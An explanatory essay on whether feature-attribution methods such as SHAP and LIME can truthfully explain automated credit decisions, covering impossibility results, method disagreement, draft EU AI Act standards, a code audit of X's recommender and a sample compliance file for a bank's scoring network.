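To show that non-computability matters in practice, researchers would need much more evidence. They would have to find a task in actual use whose correct answer depends on a continuous quantity, prove that no program can reach the required accuracy on the inputs that occur there, and identify a wrong decision that neither more digits nor better software could have prevented. To make the case for analog hardware, they would need a physical device that solves such a task despite noise and approximate inputs.

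A court or a harmonised standard (a European technical standard that can give a presumption of conformity with the law) could settle part of the question by specifying whether a system's output must be correct for the data on file or for the thing the data describe. If it must be correct only for the data on file, the theorems do not prevent a provider from meeting the requirement. If a hospital had to guarantee the correct answer for the tumour itself, the theorems would rule out that guarantee for every patient close to the limit.

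## Do computed attributions identify what decided an output?

Suppose a bank correctly calculates that a refused applicant's debt added 30 percentage points to her risk, and tells her so. That number alone doesn't show that a smaller debt would have lowered her risk, although she will probably conclude that it would. Nor does it show that debt was the reason for the refusal, although the bank may conclude that it was.

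### What attributions reveal about small changes

For many models, using an attribution to judge whether a somewhat smaller debt would have helped the applicant is no better than guessing. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the change in the model's output from the baseline. If a model is a sum of separate curves, one per input, linearity makes each input's attribution depend only on that input's curve.

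Suppose two scoring models treat income and address identically and differ only in the points they add for debt:

| Debt | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in model A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Points in model B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

For an applicant with a debt of 0.9 and a baseline of 0, both methods attribute 0.5 to debt in either model. Yet reducing the debt to 0.8 lowers her risk in model A and raises it in model B. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which model the bank uses.

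The theorem covers any two patterns of behaviour near the applicant, such as rising and falling, or changing and staying flat. Suppose a rule for reading attributions detects falling risk at least 80 percent of the time in every model where the risk falls. Then there is a model with rising risk for which the rule gives the answer "falling" at least 80 percent of the time. Answering "falling" at random 80 percent of the time, without using the attributions, would do equally well.

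The proof requires a baseline that extends beyond the applicant's immediate neighbourhood and a class of models rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. The result does not apply to linear models, or to the gradient (the slope of the output at the applicant's own values) if the question is about small enough changes. At a debt of 0.9, the slope is 1 in model A and −1 in model B, so it distinguishes the two models, but it does not show how either output responds to larger changes.

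Trained networks may not resemble the worst cases in a proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tables, including one of credit approvals, and three image collections. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range, then checked whether the attributions had indicated which direction would raise the output and whether the input mattered at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. On tables, gradients sometimes did much better, as did LIME, which fits a small linear model to the network's outputs for random variations of the example. On images, every method was close to guessing. These tests put SHAP at a disadvantage because it compares an applicant with the bank's other customers rather than with slightly different versions of herself. But an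 applicant who wants to know what to change would use the attributions to predict the effects of such small differences.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for more kinds of explanation. It defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some behaviour on other cases that the prediction alone left open. SHAP values fail this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. They fail even for additive models built from such trees, where SHAP recovers each curve's contribution exactly. If a curve may jump anywhere, its height at one debt doesn't indicate its height at another. More explanations don't help, even from an honest provider who calculates them exactly. Explanations become informative once the recipient knows a limit on the model's complexity, such as how deep its trees are or how fast its slope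 can change.

The Court of Justice suggested explaining a decision by showing a person how different data would have changed the result. For example, a bank might tell an applicant, "You would have got the loan with a debt of 0.6." This is true of that one case, but if small changes in the data can flip the model's decision, it might refuse her again at 0.59. She learns more if 0.6 is the successful case closest to her own, because the bank would then have refused every closer one. Günther and colleagues point out that ordinary software finds such cases by a rough search, with no guarantee that they are the closest.

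### Why exact Shapley values can be out of reach

Shapley values can also take too long to compute exactly. Consider a unit that outputs 1 if the weights of its switched-on inputs add up to more than a cut-off, and 0 otherwise. An input's Shapley value depends on how many sets of the other inputs exceed the cut-off only when this input is added. No known method counts those sets quickly for every choice of weights. A decision tree is easier because each path checks only certain inputs. A program can compute each path's contribution separately and add them up, so the work grows with the size of the tree and not with the number of possible input combinations.

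*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) identifies which cases of computing Shapley values are "fast", meaning that the running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

| Model | Missing inputs filled in independently of the known ones | Missing inputs estimated from the known ones |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, linear regression, sum of trees | Fast | Fast for independent inputs, hard for averages over a real dataset |
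| Classifier in which trees vote | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard |

The difficulty arises even in simple models. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) lists logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum z into a probability, among the hard cases. Dividing z among the inputs is easy, since each input's share is its weight times its difference from its average, but dividing the probability is hard. For networks whose weights and signals take only two values, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that exact SHAP values remain hard to compute even with a fixed number of layers, but become feasible to compute if the layers are narrow.

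Random sampling estimated each attribution in the 50-input scoring network within seconds, with a standard error of at most 0.01, so these results matter less for a bank than they might seem to. The remaining error is a problem only when two inputs have nearly equal attributions and the bank has to name the more important one.

### When an irrelevant input gets the credit

Even exact Shapley values can rank the inputs in a way that misleads the applicant. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no inputs, which also works for loans. Anyone with a steady job gets a risk score of 1, whatever their payment record. Without a steady job, the score is 1.5 after a missed payment and −0.5 otherwise. Our applicant has a steady job and a missed payment, so she scores 1. If all four combinations are equally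 common, the average scores are:

| What is known about the applicant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| Steady job | 1 |
| Missed payment | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Adding the job first raises the average by 0.25, and adding it second lowers the average by 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding the missed payment first raises the average by 0.5, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.25. SHAP therefore attributes her score only to the missed payment, although her score would still have been 1 with a clean record and only losing the job could have changed it.

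Létoffé and colleagues call an input irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output. Here the job guarantees the score by itself, so the missed payment is irrelevant. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) had made the same argument with a four-input decision tree. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proved that misleading cases exist for any number of yes-or-no inputs above two or three. Later examples include continuous functions of limited steepness. These examples were all constructed, so they do not show how often a trained scoring model behaves this way.

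A defender of SHAP can answer that it explains how the applicant differs from the average applicant, not what decided her score. That explanation is correct, since her score is 0.25 above the average and missed payments do go with higher scores among all applicants. But the bank would still be wrong to tell her that the missed payment decided her score.

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), the critics trace the problem to the average score that SHAP feeds into Shapley's formula, not to the formula itself. Létoffé and colleagues replace this average with 1 if the known inputs guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. The job then gets a score of 1 and the missed payment 0. They compared the five highest-ranked inputs under both versions on ten tables and a collection of handwritten digits, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The mean similarity ranged from 0 for the digits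 to 0.84 for a table of iris flowers. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the three tables with means of 0.5 or more. Checking a guarantee for a complex model also takes too long, so the software checks it on a sample of cases, and the guarantee covers only that sample.

### Selecting the relevant inputs in a linear model

Identifying the inputs that matter can go wrong even in linear regression, where the whole formula is visible. The lasso, a form of linear regression, penalizes large weights. This sets many weights to exactly 0, and the inputs with non-zero weights count as selected. Bastounis, Cucker and Hansen (2023), in *When can you trust feature selection?*, proved that no algorithm working from approximate data makes the correct selection for every problem. Even an algorithm that makes random choices cannot guarantee a success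 rate above one half from such data.

The computation can select the wrong input when two inputs are almost identical, like a customer's debt at the start and end of the month. In a test with two such inputs, only the second belonged in the correct selection. MATLAB's lasso command made the correct selection when the inputs differed by one part in 1,000. At one part in 10,000 it selected both, and at one part in a million it selected only the wrong one. Bastounis and colleagues also designed an algorithm that reads more digits until the answer is certain. It never gives a wrong answer, but it runs forever on borderline problems.

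A bank therefore cannot safely tell the applicant that her end-of-month debt, rather than the start-of-month figure, is what predicts default.

### How often methods disagree

A bank that uses two attribution methods to explain the same refusal may well get two different lists of reasons. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 percent of the data scientists said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, with a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable.

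*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared the overall rankings that SHAP and LIME produced on credit data. The two top-ten lists shared eight inputs. The reported correlation of 0.43 means that the methods agreed on the order of about 20 of the 28 pairs these inputs form. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. In the system under study, a language model writes the explanation from only the top four factors, so home ownership would lead the explanation under LIME and be missing under SHAP.

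The choice of model can also change the attributions even when the predictions stay the same, so two banks could refuse the same applicant and truthfully give her different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studied models whose predictions agree and traced the disagreement between their attributions to the hypothesis class, the type of function that a model can learn. It also cites earlier work in which SHAP and integrated gradients gave unstable results when researchers retrained the same type of network from different random seeds.

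Small technical changes affect attributions less. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined 120 cases in which researchers replaced exact input values with a few broad ranges. With three equal ranges, about 5 percent of the total SHAP attribution moved to other inputs, which reordered the middle of the ranking but left the top three the same. With five or more ranges, LIME's attributions changed no more than they did when LIME was run twice.

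Some disagreement between attribution methods is also only apparent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and fill in missing inputs in the same way, and then measuring how much of the difference is sampling error. Only the remaining difference is a real conflict. These checks are useful to researchers, but the applicant asked one question, and the bank is left with several correct answers to slightly different questions.

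### Testing attributions against known effects

Methods can agree and still be wrong, so researchers also compare attributions with the measured effects of changing inputs. A common test deletes the highest-ranked inputs one after another and records how fast the output falls. Deleting an input means replacing it with a neutral value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of this value strongly affects which method scores best, so the baseline problem affects this test too.

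*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance, and the developers must have trained the model to handle such changes. A bank that wants to test its network by blanking out fields would therefore have to include applications with blank fields in the training data.

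*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attributions to 116 internal features of a language model in the same way, by changing each feature and measuring the effect. SHAP's ranking of the features by importance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.41 for the plain weights of a linear model that read the same features. SHAP did no better than chance at identifying whether a feature pushed the output up or down. A likely reason is that SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average, which reverses the sign whenever the feature is below average.

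Anthropic's attribution graphs did better, with a correlation of 0.72, but that figure measures the influence of one feature on another, and the correlation weakened over many layers. The bracket-counting circuit in OpenAI's sparse models is more convincing, because researchers used it to predict an error before they had seen it. But those models were tiny, and nobody has shown that a circuit can predict errors as reliably in a model that a bank would use to assess documents.

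### Whether explanations help people predict a model

An inexact explanation might still help people predict what a model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the input, output and explanation, and predicts what the model will do if the input changes. The refused applicant faces this second task when she wonders whether to pay off her debt before applying again.

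Asking people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that, in such tests, a model's written reasoning helped substantially more than attributions put into words, but it mainly warns that a language model can predict the output without using the explanation. For example, it can use general knowledge of lending to judge whether a bank would still refuse someone after she had cleared all her debts. Researchers can control for this by measuring predictions with and without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does so in a two-phase design with both people and language models.

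An explanation that helps people predict a model's outputs can still be unfaithful, because a factor that is merely correlated with the real one can predict the same outputs, as in Rudin's COMPAS example. The explanation "refused because of missed payments" could predict most refusals by a network that uses only debt. It would wrongly predict approval for an unusual applicant with large debts and a perfect payment record, who is also the applicant most likely to complain.

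### The provider's freedom to choose the story

If several methods give defensible answers, whoever chooses the method can choose it for the answer it gives. Suppose a bank considers four methods, each with five baselines, and so has 20 explanations of the same refusal. If each explanation had a one-in-ten chance of omitting the applicant's recent move from the main reasons, independently of the others, the bank would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that omitted it, and every number in that explanation would be correct.

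A provider can also change the attributions by adjusting the model itself. Suppose everyone in one district has high debt and nobody elsewhere does. The model gives real applicants a score of 1 if they have both features and 0 if they have neither. Calculating Shapley values also requires scores for the combinations that never occur. If the model gives 1 for high debt outside the district and 0 for low debt inside it, debt gets the entire attribution. If it gives 0 and 1 instead, the district gets the entire attribution. Real applicants' scores are the same either way, so the provider can make the district look irrelevant without changing any decision. Günther and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also cite research on models whose explanations always look harmless, and a finding that explanations are hard to audit afterwards.

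Rerunning the score with only the district changed would not expose the trick, because that also tests an applicant who does not exist. Treating debt and district as one group helps, because the group receives an attribution of 1 in both versions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions with correlated inputs, and gives a positive result for groups. From the group's attribution, the applicant would learn that debt and district together raised her score, which is all the real cases can show.

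A regulator could prescribe the SHAP variant, baseline, software version and number of samples before the bank makes its first decision. The bank could then no longer tailor its explanation to each complaint, and anyone with access to the model could recalculate the numbers. But the prescribed method might still not be the right one, and the bank could still choose a model that looks good under it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises using Shapley values only in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Asking how an applicant differs from the median successful applicant could be such a setting, but asking why the bank refused her is too broad.

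### Questions with checkable answers

Whether a stated change to the inputs would alter the output is a question with a definite answer, which anyone with access to the model can check. In the toy network, the bank can rerun the refused application with every debt from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. These 101 runs show that the bank would have granted the loan at every tested debt up to 0.61 and refused it from 0.62 upwards. This is more useful to the applicant than the single example of 0.6, because it rules out a refusal at a lower tested debt, such as 0.59. Testing every combination of the three inputs in the same steps would take about a million runs, which is feasible, but testing every combination of 50 inputs is not.

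If an input can take any value, a limit on how steeply the model's score can change makes the complete search unnecessary. Suppose the score never changes by more than the input does, and someone wants to know whether changing the input by up to 0.05 can shift the score by 0.01. The score cannot jump, so if such a shift exists, the score must differ from the original on at least a fifth of that range. Eleven random tests would then detect it 91 percent of the time. For ten inputs that may all change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs are needed, which the bank's scoring network could complete in about a second.

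One can also look for sets of facts that guaranteed the refusal. On the four-line scorecard, the applicant's high debt, combined with any two of her other three facts (the missed payment, the recent move and the lack of savings), guarantees it. High debt was therefore the only indispensable fact. Létoffé and colleagues report fast algorithms for finding such sets in several families of models, while for others the search is computationally hard.

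The question "How much of her 70 percent came from debt?" has no answer until someone chooses a method and a baseline. An auditor can then check the arithmetic, but not whether debt decided the case. An auditor also can't verify that a list of contributing factors is complete, because rerunning the model tests only the factors someone has named.

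## What evidence could show that the duty is met

The organisation that builds a credit-scoring network is the first to check it. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of most systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, use a procedure called internal control. The provider examines its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration that the system conforms to the Act, and affixes the CE mark. No outsider has to review the documentation before a bank starts using the system.

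Notified bodies mostly check either AI in products that already needed an outside assessment, such as many medical devices, or biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied harmonised standards. Under Annex VII, a notified body can run its own tests. If all other means are insufficient, it can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters.

Market surveillance authorities check systems that are already on sale or in use. For a bank's scoring system, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Article 74 gives the supervisor full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and test data. The supervisor can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has found tests based on the data and documents insufficient.

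"Source code" is an awkward term for a neural network, because the code that multiplies and adds is much the same in every network. A particular network refuses a particular applicant because of the values of its weights. General EU law on product surveillance also lets authorities inspect embedded software where necessary, and a supervisor could argue that this includes the weights.

### The standards in preparation

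A harmonised standard would tell providers and supervisors in advance what counts as sufficient evidence. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write a standard. If it finds the result satisfactory, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and from then on the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the corresponding requirements. When the Commission described this procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, it had not yet cited any standard for the Act's high-risk requirements.

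The standards most relevant to tracing were still drafts in the second half of 2026. An earlier plan combined logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, prEN 18229-1. The draft of prEN 18229-1 that went out for comment in May covers only logging (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Transparency has moved to prEN 18229-2 (scope in StandICT.eu, *AI trustworthiness framework*) and human oversight to prEN 18229-3. DIN, Germany's standards institute, took public comments on the oversight draft until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

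The logging draft links its general requirements to levels of traceability. It has clauses on storing and protecting the logs and on the extra records for remote biometric identification. It also sets requirements for how to choose which events to log and for reassessing that choice over time. An assessor could check whether a provider followed this procedure, but two providers of similar scoring networks might still log different things.

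The draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes it as providing common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final draft stage. A separate taxonomy, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024), went to an international vote in April 2024. A taxonomy can give providers and deployers shared names for the kinds of information they exchange, but it does not show whether the information is true.

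None of these documents mentions a numerical test for explanations or reproducibility in its published scope or headings. The transparency draft's scope covers "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", and none of the logging draft's headings refers to replaying a run. The Commission's November 2026 guidelines do not provide such a test either, because they concern Article 50. Unless the final standards include one, each supervisor will have to decide how many runs must replay correctly and how well an explanation must predict the network's behaviour.

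The standard for the provider's quality management system, which is central to internal control, is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) went out for comment in 2025, and the logging draft of May 2026 lists it as a final draft.

CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure to save time. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes the comment stage can skip the formal vote, and the committee addresses the comments in the next version. A first edition could therefore be published with known objections unresolved.

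People outside the committee also find it hard to learn who writes the drafts. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work, and demanded that the Commission publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. The Commission had told the group that its departments held no documents showing the affiliations. It added in its reply to the Ombudsman that seven of its officials observe the committee but do not draft, and that standard-setting is a private activity based on consensus.

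The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied and called on the Commission to ensure greater openness in the organisations that develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026). The rules for these organisations may change anyway. Adach reports that the Commission has proposed a new law on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012 (*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

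### Provenance records and where they break off

Engineers have proposed several ways to document or measure what the Act describes in general terms. A provenance record shows where each piece of data came from, what changed it and where it went next. For the refused loan, it would link the debt figure to a credit agency's dated file, then to the version of the network, the score of 0.70, the cut-off and the loan officer's decision. A model card is a short document describing a model's purpose, training and performance.

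Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how far such a trail can be followed in a working system. They audited the recommender code that the social network X uses to select posts for its users and has published voluntarily. Such audits are rare. A review of 176 studies of algorithms found only one that had inspected source code, and that study was not about a recommender.

The published code has about 615,000 lines, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards. They began where the system assembles a user's timeline and followed each decision back to the code and data behind it. They set aside code that the live service no longer reaches. Whenever the trail led out of the published material, they recorded a dead end. They also sorted the components into four classes:

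- Class I: the logic and its values are both in the code.
- Class II: the logic is there, but X sets the values elsewhere.
- Class III: the code only calls an outside service or a hidden model.
- Class IV: the code mentions the component by name and nothing more.

They found 13 dead ends, which affect the most important decisions. To rank a post, the system predicts how likely the user is to take actions such as liking it or replying to it, multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. The release does not include the model that makes the predictions. All 30 weights default to zero, so the published code would give every post the same score, and X has not published the real values. Some filters remove posts that X's language model Grok has labelled as spam, but the release does not include Grok's instructions or define spam.

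Outdated code can also mislead an auditor. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings that the release does not define, all in code left over from 2023. If they had not checked whether the live service still used that code, they would have reported gaps in a mechanism that X had abandoned.

The audit recommends publishing the values used in production, marking which code is live, and keeping releases in step with the real system. Model cards that give Grok's instructions and its accuracy for each label would move its components from Class III to Class II. Even then, outsiders could not confirm that the published code is the code X runs. The audit covers one platform and mainly concerns a different law, the Digital Services Act, but it shows that a financial supervisor should ask a bank for a scoring system's weights, cut-off and settings as well as its code, because the code alone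 would not be enough there either.

### Questions that each role needs answered

People may not find answers to their questions even in complete technical records. Brännström and colleagues therefore began their study of a municipality's planned recruitment tool by listing 24 questions for five roles, from the candidate to the person who assesses appeals. They then modelled how information would flow through the hiring process and judged whether people in each role could get answers.

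The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. Brännström and colleagues compared the existing process with three ways of using the tool. In the lightest version, the tool only removes candidates who lack a mandatory requirement, and each role has the same answers available as in the existing process. In the fullest version, low-ranked candidates drop out without anyone looking at them, so the recruiter cannot answer "Does this candidate meet the criteria?" for any of them.

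Some of the gaps had nothing to do with AI. In the existing process, staff chose the shortlist in a meeting and did not formally record their reasons, so the manager responsible for equal treatment could not reconstruct a decision. This became partly possible when the tool replaced the first round of human scoring. But the tool also created a new gap, because it sends a minority of candidates to human evaluators instead of scoring them automatically, and its output does not show which ones. A recruiter could therefore unknowingly explain a human judgement as an automated score.

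Brännström and colleagues assessed a single planned integration using interviews and system descriptions, but did not assess whether people would understand the answers. Their method is good at finding missing information before a system goes into use. A bank could use it to discover, for example, that no one records why a loan officer confirmed a score.

### A score for explanations

Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes measuring explainability for a whole system with one number, the Explainability Debt Score. Every week, the operator samples 500 decisions and rates the explanation for each:

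Q = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Coverage is the share of the variation in the prediction that SHAP's eight highest-ranked inputs explain. Agreement is the rank correlation between SHAP and LIME. Stability measures how similar the explanations of comparable decisions remain from week to week. The debt score is the proportion of sampled decisions with a Q below 0.75.

Pathak applied the debt score for a year to one neural network that checks 50,000 transactions a day for fraud. The score rose from 0.11 to 0.23 while accuracy remained stable, so a bank that monitors only accuracy would have missed the change. Pathak also claims that the system exceeded its limit of 0.25 and that the trend had predicted this six months earlier, but the highest score in the paper's results is 0.23. The results show an increase of about 0.002 a week, while Pathak reports 0.008. At the reported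 rate, the score would have risen from 0.17 in week 26 to the limit in week 36.

A more basic problem with the formula is that it doesn't compare an explanation with what the network does when an input changes. Suppose an explanation has a coverage of 0.9 and a stability of 0.95, but the correlation between SHAP and LIME is only 0.43, as in the credit study where they disagreed about home ownership. Q is then 0.77, and the explanation passes.

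Pathak's most useful idea is to report high-stakes decisions separately. For transactions above $10,000, 62 percent of explanations fell short, compared with 23 percent overall. The overall figure is probably too high because these transactions made up at least 40 percent of each sample but only 12 percent of the volume. A bank's supervisor could likewise ask for separate results for refusals.

### A compliance file for the credit-scoring network

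Suppose a software firm sells the bank the scoring network with 50 inputs and 15,301 weights, and the applicant who scored 0.70 complains to the financial supervisor. The firm and the bank could assemble the following file.

| Meaning of tracing | From the software firm | From the bank | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the run | Weights, software versions, number format, hardware | Stored inputs, network version and score for each applicant | Rerun a random sample and compare every bit |
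| Excluding outside influences | Exact description of the network, limit on the rounding error | List of scores close to the cut-off | Recalculate those scores with exact fractions |
| Dividing the output among its sources | Attribution method and baseline, fixed in advance; training data | Attributions for each refusal | Recalculate the attributions, then change inputs and rerun |
| Giving the main reasons | Access for rerunning altered applications | Letter to the applicant, cut-off, loan officer's notes | Rerun every change the letter mentions |

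The replay evidence is the easiest to produce. If the supervisor replays 300 randomly chosen applications and all of them match, the supervisor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one record in a hundred would fail. The firm should also give the supervisor a hash of the weights when it releases each version, so that the firm cannot later hand over a different network from the one it sold.

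A replay cannot detect a wrong input. If the credit agency reported a debt that the applicant had already repaid, the network will return 0.70 again. A provenance record would at least identify the agency's file and its date, which the applicant could then dispute. The bank may never have logged her inputs, or it may have deleted the logs before she complains, since under Articles 19 and 26 they generally only have to be kept for six months.

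To rule out outside influences, the supervisor needs to recalculate only the scores near the cut-off, because ordinary rounding cannot turn a score of 0.70 into an approval. It should also check the steps before and after the network, such as the conversion of foreign debts into euros and the setting that contains the cut-off. The published code for X's recommender left out values of this kind.

This part of the file would show that the server followed the network's formula, but not that the applicant's risk was really 70 percent. The usual way to test that figure is to check whether about 70 percent of people with such scores default. But the bank refuses everyone above 50 percent, so it never learns whether they would have repaid. Its own records can confirm the network's accuracy only for people it accepted.

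The supervisor can recalculate the attributions with the method the firm named in advance, then test the bank's explanation by changing inputs. If the bank writes that the applicant's debt decided the case, rerunning the model with a lower debt should lead to approval. The file still cannot prove that the bank has named every factor.

The influence of past loans is easier to test in this network than in a large model. Training it on 100,000 loans, with 20 passes through the data, takes roughly 90 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in under a minute. The supervisor could therefore retrain the network without the loans from one district and see how much the applicant's estimated risk changes. It would also have to repeat the original training with different random starting values. If changing those values alone shifts her estimated risk by three percentage points, a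 two-point shift after leaving out the district is not evidence that its loans influenced the estimate.

The applicant sees the letter with the main reasons, and the supervisor can easily check whether each statement in it is true. It is harder to tell whether the bank left out a reason on purpose, which requires comparing thousands of letters. The supervisor could rerun all refused applications with a longer stay at the current address and count how many become approvals. If 20,000 out of 100,000 do, but only 50 letters mention the address, the bank would need to explain why so few do.

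The supervisor would still depend on the loan officer's notes to learn why the officer did not override the score. If the officer wrote only "confirmed", no analysis of the network can supply the missing reason. The bank also needs a contract that lets it rerun altered applications on the firm's system to test whether its explanation is true.
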